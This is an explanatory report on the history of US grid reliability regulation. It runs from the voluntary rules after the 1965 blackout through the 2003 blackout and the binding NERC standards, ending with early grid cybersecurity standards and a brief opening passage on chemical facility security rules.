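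Renewing CFATS then became politically harder. By May 2025 Paul chaired the Senate homeland security committee, which would normally consider any new bill on CFATS. He has continued to set conditions on renewing security laws, insisting in October 2026 that any long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The White House had also turned against CFATS. President Trump had proposed ending it in 2020, and his budget request for 2027 would abolish the chemical inspection programme and its 223 positions, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

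Trade associations have been the most persistent supporters of revival. The American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act* calls for Congress to reinstate the rules quickly, and Byer says that unions and law enforcement groups want them back too. Coyle, who had supported CFATS for years, declared it dead at the start of 2025. In Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), he wrote that reviving it would be difficult but that Congress might be willing to authorise a stronger ChemLock. He has suggested limiting lawsuits after a terrorist attack against companies that had adopted a minimum set of security measures. This would give companies a financial reason to take part, but participation would remain voluntary.

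## Why grid reliability rules stayed voluntary from 1965 to 2003

Electricity companies operated under voluntary reliability rules for nearly four decades, despite large blackouts in 1965, 1967, 1977 and 1996, while chemical makers relied on their own security code for about five years before federal rules took effect.

### The blackout of 1965

*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, by FERC lawyers First and Faugust (2025), traces the industry's shared rules to 1962, when utilities formed an informal committee to write voluntary "operating guides" for connected networks.

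On 9 November 1965 a relay at a hydroelectric plant in Ontario disconnected one of five lines carrying power toward Toronto. Engineers had set the relay to react well below the load the line could safely carry, which the plant's operators did not know. The other four lines overloaded and disconnected within seconds. The plant's power surged south into New York State, and the network broke apart. About 30 million people lost power, some for 13 hours.

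Utilities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey had spare power that might have kept New York City running. That power began flowing to the city automatically, but the connecting lines shut down because they were too weak to carry it. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, concluded that utilities needed stronger connections and closer joint planning.

### The bill of 1967

The commission had nearly finished drafting a law when a second large blackout struck. On 5 June 1967, a high-voltage line in Pennsylvania, carrying more power than it ever had, heated up and sagged too close to a smaller line beneath it. This caused a short circuit that shut the line down, and a control system automatically disconnected the power station that fed it. About 13 million people in four states lost power, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (1967).

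Quick load shedding, which means cutting off some customers so that demand falls to match the remaining supply, might have limited the damage. Automatic equipment had recently done this in southern California and kept the rest of the system running. But of the twelve members of the Pennsylvania-New Jersey-Maryland power pool, only Jersey Central could automatically drop a large share of its customers' demand. Two others planned to install the equipment.

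On 8 June the commission sent Congress the Electric Power Reliability Act. The bill would have required utilities to join regional councils, or be represented on them, and the councils would have planned new lines and power stations together. The councils could have proposed reliability standards, which the commission could have made mandatory. The commission could also have written its own standards, for example on load shedding, and ordered utilities to connect their systems. New high-voltage lines would have needed the commission's clearance. In return, utilities could have received some protection from antitrust lawsuits over their joint plans.

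The industry's main defence was its record. Robert Gerdes, president of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told a House committee in 1969 that customers had electricity 99.98 per cent of the time, or all but about an hour and three-quarters a year. But such an average is a poor measure of the risk of a regional collapse. A 13-hour blackout once every twenty years averages only 39 minutes a year, so a utility could suffer one and still report 99.98 per cent.

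State regulators objected for other reasons. In the Senate Commerce Committee hearings *Electric Power Reliability* (1968), the chairman of New Mexico's commission called parts of the bill unnecessary and said it would take decisions about power lines away from people who understood local conditions. An Idaho commissioner said utilities in the Northwest had solved their problems by cooperating, and pointed to a new western council whose 40 members included private, public and federal power systems.

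Arguments about where to build power lines also complicated the debate over the bill. A proposed line near the Civil War battlefield at Antietam, Maryland, was then causing a public dispute, and some members of Congress wanted to add a federal environmental council with extensive powers over such projects. Carver (1969), a member of the Federal Power Commission, complained in *Legislating for Electric Power Reliability* that this would slow construction of lines the grid needed. He also doubted that compulsory councils would settle the economic conflicts between private companies, public utilities and cooperatives.

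By June 1969, eight reliability bills with more than fifty sponsors were pending in Congress. Neither the commission nor the new Nixon administration had its own bill pending, and Congress passed none of the eight.

### The industry's own council

Utility executives persuaded Warren Magnuson, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, to let the industry act first. In June 1968 they founded the National Electric Reliability Council, which later became NERC.

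The Federal Power Commission had recommended a national council but judged that this one fell short. Membership was voluntary, and no agency could make the council's criteria binding. In 1969, a utility that refused to install load-shedding equipment faced no more federal legal pressure than it had before the blackouts.

NERC had a small staff and relied on volunteers from the utilities. Regional councils developed their own criteria for planning and running the grid, and NERC used these to write national guidance. If a utility fell short, engineers from neighbouring companies could urge it to improve, but they could not fine it. In 1980 a NERC committee was still discussing whether its criteria should be rules.

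In POWER's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming. Are you ready to comply?*, Jim Stanton, who worked for the power producer Calpine, wrote that NERC relied on peer pressure and public notice of violations. But regional councils generally kept the details of violations confidential, so customers and politicians could put little pressure on any particular company.

Peer pressure still had some force among neighbouring utilities, whose engineers dealt with each other daily and might need each other's power in an emergency. It was weaker among other companies. Stanton says that cooperatives, city-owned utilities and independent producers often could not spare people for NERC's many committees, and that they suspected larger companies of writing standards to suit their own business. Stanton was not a neutral observer, since Calpine competed with those larger companies, but small firms plainly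 had less say in rules that volunteers wrote.

### The New York blackout of 1977

On 13 July 1977 lightning struck high-voltage lines north of New York City. Consolidated Edison, the city's utility, lost several connections to neighbouring utilities over the next hour. Its operator did not cut off enough customers in time, and the whole system collapsed. About nine million people lost power, some for 25 hours, and looting and arson broke out in parts of the city.

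The 1977 blackout was worse for New York City than the 1965 one, but it put less pressure on the national system of voluntary rules. The failure stayed within Consolidated Edison's territory, so investigators concentrated on that company's equipment, training and decisions. State officials already regulated the company and could demand improvements. Neighbouring utilities could also point out that their own systems had survived.

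The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 allowed the Department of Energy to recommend reliability standards to the industry but not to impose them. The act had a larger effect on reliability by beginning to open electricity generation to competition.

### Why competition weakened voluntary rules

Before utilities faced competition, about 200 large ones generated power, transmitted it and sold it to customers in their own territories (Abel, Parker and Stitt, *Electric Utility Restructuring*, 2005). State regulators usually let these utilities recover their spending on reliability from customers, who had no other supplier.

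A 1992 law expanded competition in wholesale power, and in 1996 FERC ordered utilities to carry competitors' electricity over their lines. A company could now lose business if its costs were too high, and it could earn more by trading power over long distances, which some reliability rules made harder.

In a hypothetical case, a company owns a line with a safe limit of 2,000 megawatts and also sells power across it. Electricity costs $40 less per megawatt-hour at one end than at the other, so the company makes an extra $48,000 by sending 300 megawatts over the limit for four hours. Usually nothing goes wrong, and if the line does fail, the blackout may mainly affect other companies' customers. Peer pressure might no longer be enough to prevent this, since a competitor who complains may also be trying to win the sale.

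Competition also changed how companies used the grid. Utilities had built many of the lines between their territories to help each other in emergencies and to exchange limited amounts of power. Abel and colleagues say that a competitive market needed much more capacity between regions, and that most experts thought the change was making the grid less reliable.

There is less evidence that companies caused major blackouts by breaking rules for profit. The Department of Energy's *The Relationship between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability* (2006) notes that the official investigation of the 2003 blackout did not find restructuring to be a cause. Competition gave companies a stronger motive to neglect precautions, but utilities had also done so when they were monopolies.

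### The western outages and contracts with fines

In the summer of 1996 the western grid failed twice. The first failure, on 2 July, began with a sagging line in Idaho. On 10 August lines in the Northwest also sagged into trees, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the region's grid, had already lost several lines that day but had not widely informed its neighbours. Its operators did not realise that losing one more line could start a cascade.

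The N-1 criterion should have prevented this failure, but voluntary rules did not ensure that operators had studied whether the system could survive the loss of another line or generator. The failure also involved a federal agency, which was not competing for profit.

Western utilities responded with a contract scheme called the Reliability Management System. From 1999, companies that signed agreed to meet certain standards and pay fines if they did not. Fines could reach the greater of $10,000 or $10 per megawatt. If fined on its 2,000-megawatt line, the company in the example above would pay $20,000 and keep $28,000 of its extra profit.

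The fines were small, but the scheme improved on peer pressure. It set specific obligations in place of a general duty to cooperate, and a company that ignored a finding against it would now be breaking a contract. Managers would also have to explain even a small fine to their superiors.

The main flaw in the western council's reliability agreements was that members did not have to sign them. FERC's *RR07-11-000 Adjudicatory Order* explains that every member recognised the council's criteria, but the criteria were contractually binding only on those that had signed an agreement. Companies that expected to break the rules had the most reason not to sign. While it waited for a law, NERC also tried contracts with regional councils elsewhere, which had the same weakness.

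### Two expert panels ask for a law

Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electric Industry Issues Forum* (1997) reports that NERC decided at the start of 1997 to stop relying on peer pressure and require compliance with its standards. NERC had no legal power to require compliance. In April the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still described grid reliability as a "voluntary function". Grid reliability affects nuclear safety because losing grid power raises the risk of an accident at many plants.

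The Department of Energy had set up a task force in January in response to the western outages. Philip Sharp, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana, chaired it. *DOE Electric Reliability TF Meeting Minutes* records that the deputy energy secretary, Charles Curtis, asked the members whether "voluntarism" would be enough in a competitive industry.

In November 1997 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force proposed a law under which FERC would approve and oversee a private body that set reliability standards (*Maintaining Bulk-Power Reliability Through Use of a Self-Regulating Organization*, 1998). Its final report, in September 1998, made 28 recommendations, 15 of them about turning NERC into such a body. According to a Reuters story reproduced in *Reliability TF Final Report* (1998), the task force concluded that opening wholesale markets to competition should not damage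 reliability if the industry's institutions changed too.

NERC had assembled its own panel in August 1997. The panel reported in December and reached much the same conclusion, that NERC should become an independent organisation, overseen by governments, with power to set standards, measure compliance and punish violations.

Both panels favoured audited self-regulation. NERC modelled its plans on American stock exchanges, which discipline their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. This arrangement would keep the industry's engineers involved in writing the rules. It also suited a grid that crosses the Canadian border, because a shared organisation could write standards for both countries, whereas an American agency had no power to regulate utilities in Ontario.

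### The agreed bill and its failures

The industry took longer to agree on the wording of a law. Attendees at a September 1998 meeting sent NERC's draft back for more work, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Special Report* (1998). One industry representative suggested that if companies let reliability decline, something would correct it, but asked colleagues, "do you want the government to do it?"

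First and Faugust identify two main disputes, one over the agreements under which regional councils would carry out the national rules and the other over the balance between state and federal authority. NERC, the Department of Energy and industry groups combined parts of several drafts, and NERC's board approved the result on 1 February 1999. Its supporters included associations of private utilities, city-owned utilities, rural cooperatives, independent power producers and large industrial customers, as well as the energy trader Enron.

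This was an unusually broad coalition, and several members of Congress put the language into bills. But the bills also dealt with much more divisive questions about electricity markets:

| Year | Bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton administration's competition bill | Did not pass |
| 1998 | DeLay-Markey bill, which would also have made utilities sell power stations | Did not pass |
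| 1999 | New Clinton administration bill and two others containing language based on NERC's text | Did not pass |
| 2000 | Senate bill on reliability alone | Passed the Senate; the House did not act |
| 2002 | Senate energy bill with a reliability section | Passed the Senate; negotiations with the House failed |

### Why the voluntary system lasted so long

The grid's good technical record partly explains why reliability rules stayed voluntary. Lee White, who chaired the Federal Power Commission in 1967 and wanted a law, told senators that American electricity was already more reliable than any other country's. He described a case in California in which the grid lost about 400 megawatts of generation, roughly as much as the loss that helped start the mid-Atlantic blackout, and no customer lost power. Successes like that were common and rarely made the news. But they do not show that the rules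 had to be voluntary, because they came from connecting systems and sharing reserves, which a law could also have encouraged.

Monopoly helps explain why utilities usually followed the rules. They could pass the costs on to customers, and they did not compete with the neighbours who asked them to comply. But even a monopoly had a reason to leave load shedding to others. A utility that cuts off its own customers to save the wider grid takes the complaints, while its neighbours get much of the benefit. In 1967, most of the mid-Atlantic companies had not installed equipment to shed load automatically on a large scale.

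Industry influence mattered most in the 1960s. Executives got more time from Magnuson, and the presidents of six power companies were among the witnesses at his committee's hearings in Salt Lake City and Las Vegas in April 1968. The industry then founded NERC, which gave Congress a reason to wait and see whether the industry could manage on its own. Industry influence is a poor explanation for the years after 1999, when most of the industry was asking for a law.

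State and federal regulators were rivals throughout this period. In 1968, state commissions feared losing control of power lines, and thirty years later the same division of authority was still holding up NERC's draft. The rivalry delayed agreement on the text, but it does not explain why Congress failed to act once a broad coalition had accepted a compromise.

From 1999 the main obstacle was probably that the reliability provisions were part of a broader electricity bill. Members of Congress who wanted wider changes to electricity markets had a reason not to pass the provisions separately, because their popularity might help the rest of the bill pass. That strategy became riskier after California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 and the collapse of Enron, which made many people suspicious of competition in electricity. Some states that had planned to let customers choose their supplier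 delayed doing so, and California suspended its competitive market.

The Senate's vote in 2000 shows that a separate bill could pass at least one chamber. The text was not the problem either, since Congress adopted it almost word for word in 2005. By 31 July 2003 the House and Senate had each passed another large energy bill with a reliability section, but they had not agreed on a common version when the grid failed on 14 August.

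## The 2003 blackout and the law that made grid standards binding

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The next day the US and Canadian governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable.

### The afternoon in Ohio

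The day was hot, but FirstEnergy had handled higher demand before. At 15:05, just before FirstEnergy's first important line failed, the grid met the N-1 criterion, meaning it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

By then two sets of monitoring tools had stopped working. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability for FirstEnergy and 36 other grid operators, used software to estimate the state of the grid and test what would happen if a line failed. Shortly after noon the software gave bad results because it treated a disconnected line as working. An analyst fixed the error, forgot to turn the automatic runs back on, and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed and the model didn't account for it. The software did not fully recover until 16:04.

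FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled at 14:14. The main server failed at 14:41, and the backup, which had taken over the stalled program, failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server but did not ask the control room operators whether the alarms were working again. The operators did not know the alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

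| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit on Lake Erie shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), calls about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line hits a tree while carrying 44 per cent of its rated load |
| 15:32 | A second line hits a tree, at 88 per cent of its rated load |
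| 15:39 | Smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland begin to fail |
| 15:41 | A third high-voltage line hits a tree, at 93 per cent of its emergency limit |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells computer staff that the system is not updating |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line from eastern Ohio disconnects, and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | The cascade is essentially over |

The three lines hit trees because the trees had grown too tall; none of the lines was carrying more than its emergency limit. Under the third line, investigators found that someone had recently removed a 14-year-old tree from the middle of the strip FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear. The company cleared each line every five years, so its crews should have dealt with that tree at least twice.

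FirstEnergy received several warnings by telephone. AEP called again at 15:19 about the line that had disconnected. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage swings and said at 15:42, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." A tree-trimming crew saw the second line hit a tree but reported the wrong line. FirstEnergy's operators worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what they had heard. At about 15:56, they still thought the main problem was on someone else's system.

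Cutting off some customers could have stopped the blackout. The task force estimated that FirstEnergy needed to drop 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed, though it may have been too late by 15:46. That was about 22 per cent of the area's demand, but only about 2 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout cut off. FirstEnergy had no equipment to do this automatically and did not try to do it manually. Its operators did not understand the danger in time. Even if they had, they might have been as reluctant to cut off customers as utilities were in the 1960s.

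### How the failure spread

The Sammis-Star line had not touched a tree when its relay disconnected it. The relay had responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit. It measured impedance, the ratio of the line's voltage to its current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so impedance falls sharply. A severe overload can have a similar effect. If the voltage drops by 10 per cent and the current doubles, for example, impedance falls to 45 per cent of its normal value. Relays on other lines in Ohio and Michigan disconnected them for the same reason, which helped the failure spread faster than operators could respond.

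With the direct routes into northern Ohio closed, power surged from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario towards Michigan. Lines along that route then disconnected, which cut off much of the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid and left it with too little generation to meet demand. More than 500 generating units at 265 power plants shut down. Most of New England and part of western New York kept their power because local supply and demand came back into balance. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

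Ontario lost power even though NERC's rules had been legally binding there since 1 May 2002, according to NERC's *Milestones*. Ontario could enforce the rules against its own companies but not against one in Ohio. The task force also found no technical way for one region to have protected itself. This was a strong argument for binding rules across the whole connected grid.

### The rules that companies broke

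NERC's investigators identified seven violations of its rules:

| Organisation | Violation |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Did not return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line |
| FirstEnergy | Did not warn neighbouring systems of the emergency |
| FirstEnergy | Did not use its analysis software to assess the state of the grid |
| FirstEnergy | Had monitoring equipment that did not alert operators to important changes |
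| MISO | Did not tell other regional coordinators about potential problems |
| MISO | Used out-of-date information to monitor the grid |
| MISO and PJM, AEP's regional coordinator | Had no joint procedure for dealing with an overload near their boundary |

This list does not include the overgrown trees. NERC had no specific standard for keeping trees away from lines, although the task force argued that companies needed to control trees to meet a more general rule. FirstEnergy trimmed its trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, but a study for the investigation concluded that normal practice was not good enough.

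Enforcing the existing rules might have led FirstEnergy to improve its monitoring and respond sooner, but it might not have kept the power lines from touching trees. The industry also needed new rules. The task force said only that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout.

NERC was in a weak position to fix these problems. Its members voted on the standards, and its $13 million annual budget came from regional councils that depended on the companies they oversaw. Audits varied in quality, and companies did not have to correct the problems auditors found.

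### Causes repeated from earlier blackouts

The task force compared the 2003 blackout with seven earlier blackouts and near-failures. It found six recurring problems: overgrown trees, operating outside safe limits, failing to recognise and report emergencies, poor training, too little information about the wider region, and badly coordinated relays. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm and monitoring system also failed without an adequate backup, which had not happened in the earlier events.

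Investigators of earlier blackouts had already recommended ways to deal with several of these problems:

| Earlier recommendation | FirstEnergy in August 2003 |
|---|---|
| Pay special attention to trees near lines after good growing seasons | Three major lines hit overgrown trees |
| Put up a display in the control room showing which lines are out | No such display |
| Train operators on a full-scale simulator | No simulator training |
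| Install automatic load shedding where it is missing | No automatic scheme for falling voltage around Cleveland and Akron |

NERC had no effective way to track whether companies acted on such recommendations, which is probably the clearest evidence against the voluntary system. The industry had known about these weaknesses for years, and a company could leave them unfixed without penalty.

### Why the law took two more years

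The task force made 46 recommendations and considered a law making reliability standards binding the most important. Congress already had a suitable text, but it was part of two large energy bills still pending in April 2004, so its passage depended on the rest of those bills, as it had before the blackout. The House had passed a final version of one in November 2003, but supporters in the Senate could not get the 60 votes needed to end debate. One major dispute was whether to shield from lawsuits the makers of MTBE, a petrol additive that had polluted groundwater.

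First and Faugust credit the blackout with creating the political momentum for a law. That seems right, but the delay shows that even after a disaster and with an agreed text, Congress still had to settle unrelated arguments or separate the reliability provisions from them.

In the meantime, the task force urged FERC to enforce reliability as far as its existing powers allowed, though those powers did not fully cover many of the organisations that needed to follow the rules. In August 2004 the task force announced a progress report, noting several accomplishments but also major challenges ahead (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk*, 2004).

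### Ninety measurable standards

NERC used the delay to turn its guidance into rules that a regulator could enforce. Since 1987, its operating policies had combined requirements, worded with "shall", and advice, worded with "should". Its board said in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory, but NERC had no power to require it.

The task force found that many of the rules were too vague to enforce. Those on operator training, backup control rooms and line ratings, for example, lacked measurable tests. An auditor can use control-room records to check whether a company restored its grid to a safe state within 30 minutes, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a rule requiring "adequate" training.

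In November 2004 NERC finished combining its operating policies, planning standards and compliance requirements into 90 measurable standards, which it called "Version 0". Its board adopted them in February 2005, and they took effect on 1 April, though compliance was still voluntary. Because NERC had mostly translated existing rules, the standards left some of the gaps that the blackout had exposed, but they gave Congress and FERC a starting point.

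### How Section 215 works

President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005, adding Section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The new section allowed FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards under its supervision. In February 2006, FERC issued Order 672, which set out how it would choose that organisation and approve the standards. FERC certified NERC that July.

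The law applies to all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system in the continental United States. This includes federal agencies, city-owned utilities and cooperatives, many of which are largely outside FERC's other powers. Bonneville, the federal agency at the centre of the August 1996 blackout, therefore has to comply.

NERC generally applies its standards to transmission lines of at least 100 kilovolts and to individual generators above about 20 megawatts. It registers each company by the work it does, such as owning generators or operating transmission lines, and each standard lists the kinds of work it covers. NERC can also register a smaller company if it could materially affect reliability. A company that objects can appeal to NERC and then to FERC, but First and Faugust count only about 35 appeals since 2007. For years NERC had 1,200 to 1,400 registered organisations.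 The number recently passed 1,800 after FERC pushed NERC to add more wind and solar operators.

Industry experts help NERC draft each standard, and both the public and the industry groups that vote on it can comment. The law requires NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates, but also to give them and other interested parties fair representation. These aims can conflict because the people who know most about running a grid usually work for companies that will have to pay for any new rule.

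FERC can approve a standard, send back all or part of it with reasons, or order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it cannot write a standard itself. FERC also approves NERC's budget and rules, and the law provides for fees that NERC's members do not control. This addressed the task force's concern that NERC depended on the industry for money.

The regional bodies, which numbered eight in 2007 and now number six, check compliance through audits and spot checks. Companies also report their own violations, and FERC can investigate a company directly.

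The regional bodies handle most penalty cases under NERC's penalty guidelines, which FERC approves. A company can challenge a penalty before FERC. By law, a fine must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take into account the company's efforts to fix it.

### What one violation can cost

At $10 per megawatt, the largest fine under the western contract scheme for a case involving 3,000 megawatts was $30,000. The federal maximum does not depend on the number of megawatts:

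| Rules | Maximum fine for one violation, 3,000-megawatt case |
|---|---|
| Western contracts, 1999 | $30,000 |
| Federal standards, June 2007 | about $1 million per day |
| Federal standards, 2025 | $1,584,648 per day |

The 2025 daily maximum is about 53 times the western fine. A 30-day violation could bring a total fine of $47.5 million. NERC's guidelines, last updated in 2021, set a lower limit of $1,291,894 per day.

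A company that stood to make an extra $48,000 by overloading a line for an afternoon could pay the western fine and still profit. Under the 2025 limit, even a 4 per cent chance of the maximum fine would outweigh that gain. In practice the deterrent is weaker, because most violations lead to far less than the maximum fine. But some penalties are large. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

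### The first binding standards

When NERC applied for certification in April 2006, it submitted 102 standards, made up of the original 90 and 12 newer ones. The total had risen to 107 by the time FERC ruled on them in Order 693, on 16 March 2007. FERC approved 83 and expected companies to keep following the others voluntarily as good practice.

FERC also considered extending the rules to more of the grid. Municipal utilities objected that this could burden hundreds of small organisations that had little effect on reliability. FERC accepted NERC's narrower definition for the time being, but maintained that its legal authority went further.

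The first standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007. FERC also approved eight regional standards for the West, which its *Energy Policy Act Section 215* (2007) describes as continuing reliability practices already in use there.

Enforceable grid standards came 22 months after the law. The chemical security rules took effect only eight months after Congress authorised them, but the Department of Homeland Security then took more than five years to approve its first site plan. The grid had the advantage that NERC had spent years preparing for its new role, companies already knew most of the rules, and the regional bodies had grown out of existing councils.

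### Whether the grid became more reliable

The law clearly made the rules easier to enforce, but whether it reduced blackouts is much harder to tell. Between 1965 and 2003, the United States had at least six blackouts that each affected five million people or more, or about one every six years. At that rate, there would be about three in twenty years, or one or two if binding standards halved the rate. Even if the standards made no difference, there would be roughly a one-in-six chance of having no more than one, so two decades with that few would be encouraging but not conclusive.

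Wider outage statistics don't settle the question either. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, a 2024 paper by the law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman, cites a tenfold rise in major American outages between the mid-1980s and 2012. Most of that period came before the standards were binding. The paper also notes that most outages start on local distribution lines, which the standards generally do not cover. The rise is therefore poor evidence that Section 215 failed, even though it strongly suggests that power cuts were a growing problem.

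Tree contacts and relay failures would be a fairer test, because they helped cause the western outages of 1996 as well as the 2003 blackout. But companies began fixing these problems before the law took effect. Consumers Power in Michigan, for example, changed relays soon after the blackout to make them less likely to mistake an overload for a distant short circuit. Any fall in such failures after 2007 could therefore be partly due to the blackout itself.

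The number of violations is also hard to interpret, because more violations could mean that companies were behaving worse or that auditors were looking harder. NERC has changed its approach to enforcement as well. According to First and Faugust, it began with rigid rules and lengthy procedures, then shifted its focus towards the violations that posed the greatest risk.

Binding standards did not end cascading failures. On 8 September 2011 the loss of a single high-voltage line in Arizona led to a blackout that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. FERC and NERC staff found that operators had not been running the grid so that it could survive the loss of that line, and had too little information about neighbouring systems. Both problems had contributed to the 2003 blackout, and they recurred even though regulators could now punish companies for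 breaking the rules.

### The Texas outage of February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold caused a long power failure in Texas and other parts of the South and Midwest. People died of hypothermia, in house fires and from carbon monoxide poisoning. Macey and colleagues cite a Texas state estimate of at least 210 deaths and $80 billion to $130 billion in economic damage, many times the estimated American cost of the 2003 blackout.

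The 2003 blackout began with failing transmission lines, while the 2021 disaster happened mainly because cold disabled power plants and their fuel supplies. After a cold spell in 2014, NERC had explained in detail how equipment failed and recommended improvements, but Texas grid operators ignored the recommendations, according to a *Texas Tribune* investigation that Macey and colleagues cite. NERC adopted three revised standards on preparing for winter after the 2021 disaster.

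This resembles what happened before 2003. Investigators identified a weakness, companies could ignore their advice, and stronger rules followed a much larger failure. Section 215 had given regulators the power to make such advice binding, but someone still had to turn it into a standard. The outage is therefore stronger evidence that rule-writing was slow than that binding rules do not work.

### Whether the industry has too much influence

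Macey and colleagues argue that NERC's structure no longer suits the grid. They accept that it performed admirably for decades, when most utilities were regulated monopolies and regulators knew whom to blame for a failure. Competition, they say, has since weakened companies' incentives to protect reliability and blurred responsibility. After the Texas outage, for instance, the head of the state's utility commission resigned, saying that gas companies, power producers, grid operators and lawmakers all shared the blame.

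In 1997, NERC's expert panel expected self-regulation to survive competition if the rules were binding and the government supervised it. Macey and colleagues doubt that this arrangement is enough, because the industry still supplies much of the expertise and data behind the rules. They say that NERC knows most about conventional power plants and has paid too little attention to batteries, flexible demand and stronger connections between regions. They also argue that outdated standards help fossil fuel companies by supporting market rules that suit renewable energy poorly. They want the government to have more direct control.

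They still think technical expertise is the best argument for NERC. A government agency that wrote every standard itself would need many of the same engineers and might still rely on companies for information.

First and Faugust defend the current model, arguing that it combines the industry's technical knowledge with real federal oversight and has adapted as the grid has changed. They cite new standards for extreme weather and FERC's push to bring more wind and solar operators under the rules. Because they work at FERC, they see the system up close but also have a reason to view the agency's role favorably.

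FERC can order NERC to address a problem, which is a good answer to the charge that the industry can keep a subject off the agenda. This power does less to ensure that the resulting standard is strict, because the industry still helps write it and votes on it. If FERC finds the standard too weak, it has to send it back and wait for another version.

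## Grid cybersecurity rules, from the temporary standard of 2003 to the binding ones

Slammer, a computer worm released on 25 January 2003, disrupted internet services for several hours and reached the control systems of at least two North American electricity organisations. Noble (2003), in *Request to Approve Proposed Cyber Security Standard*, told the companies that vote on NERC's rules that no customers had lost power. But for several hours neither organisation could run its part of the grid from its main control centre.

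Charles Noble, who worked on information security at ISO New England, the region's grid operator, chaired the industry team that had drafted a cybersecurity standard. He wrote that experts who studied the two incidents believed the draft's measures would have prevented at least one of them. NERC's usual procedure would have taken two years or more, so the team used a faster one for urgent matters, which gave Urgent Action 1200 its name. Noble also warned that the federal government or the states might impose their own rules if the industry did nothing.

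Companies first voted on the temporary standard in May 2003, before the blackout that August, so it was not a response to the blackout. NERC was answering objections by 16 June, the companies approved the standard that month, and NERC adopted it in August. Its first renewal began on 13 August 2004, which suggests that the original one-year term began the day before the blackout. The blackout did influence later rules. FERC (2008) counted 13 cybersecurity recommendations among the blackout task force's 46 and used some of them when it reviewed the binding standards.

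### What Urgent Action 1200 required

The standard had 16 sections:

| Subject | What a company had to have |
|---|---|
| Management | A security policy, under a named senior manager |
| Inventory | A list of "critical cyber assets" |
| Computers and networks | An electronic perimeter, access controls, monitoring of access, systems management, test procedures |
| Buildings | A physical perimeter, access controls, monitoring of access |
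| People and information | Background screening and a list of who had access, training, protection of sensitive information |
| Emergencies | Response plans for electronic and for physical incidents, recovery plans |

The electronic perimeter was the boundary around the network that connected a company's critical computers. The company had to document each way in, control who used it, and keep records of physical access for six months.

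NERC defined critical cyber assets as the computers, software, data and networks that supported the running of the bulk power system. But it left out the control systems and electronic relays inside power stations and substations, so the standard mainly protected control centres. Joe Weiss, a consultant at the engineering firm KEMA, objected in comments that NERC collected in the same file as Bugh's *Comment Form* (2003). He argued that people had already shown hackers could get into power station and substation controls. An attacker who could open the circuit breakers at a substation would not need to enter the control centre.

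FERC's *Staff Preliminary Assessment* (2006) of NERC's proposed standards found that the wording let each company set its own level of protection. The section on electronic access did not specify what the controls had to do, so almost any control would have satisfied it. Companies had to list their equipment but mostly did not have to look for weaknesses or fix the ones they found. Compliance usually depended on whether a document existed and was up to date.

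### What utilities objected to

In May the standard won the two-thirds majority it needed, but NERC replied to companies that had voted against it and then held a second ballot. On 16 June Noble and a NERC official took questions from these companies by telephone, and NERC (2003) published a summary that names the speakers.

Many complaints were about cost and clarity. Ken Skroback of the Alabama Electric Cooperative thought the reporting burden was too high, and said the need for so many clarifications showed how ambiguous the text was. Wayne Lewis of Progress Energy wanted a field trial before companies had to keep records. Barry Gee of National Grid said fines were inappropriate, and NERC agreed. When Mark Bennet of Gainesville, Florida, said some critical computers had no effect on the wider grid, he was told that each company would decide which of its own assets were critical. NERC kept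 this approach in the first binding rules, where it caused serious trouble.

Other critics thought the standard was too weak. Kevin Perry of Southwest Power Pool, a regional grid organisation, called it "too watered-down" and hoped that the lack of audits would not set a precedent. His organisation voted for it anyway, but its president, John Marschewski, then asked NERC to make the permanent standard tougher, especially on background checks. He pointed out that insiders caused most security problems, yet NERC had diluted this requirement in its replies to comments. Linda Campbell of Florida's regional council had complained on the call that companies would now have to check only new employees, and that nobody could have guessed this from the text.

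NERC did not change the text between the two ballots, but it probably gained votes by narrowing enforcement. The standard applied to companies that owned or operated power stations and transmission lines, among others, but in 2004 only control areas and reliability coordinators would have to report whether they complied. Control areas balanced supply and demand in their part of the grid, and reliability coordinators oversaw the wider region. Ed Schwerdt of the Northeast's regional council said this focus was critical to winning support, and that his council was reconsidering its vote against the standard.

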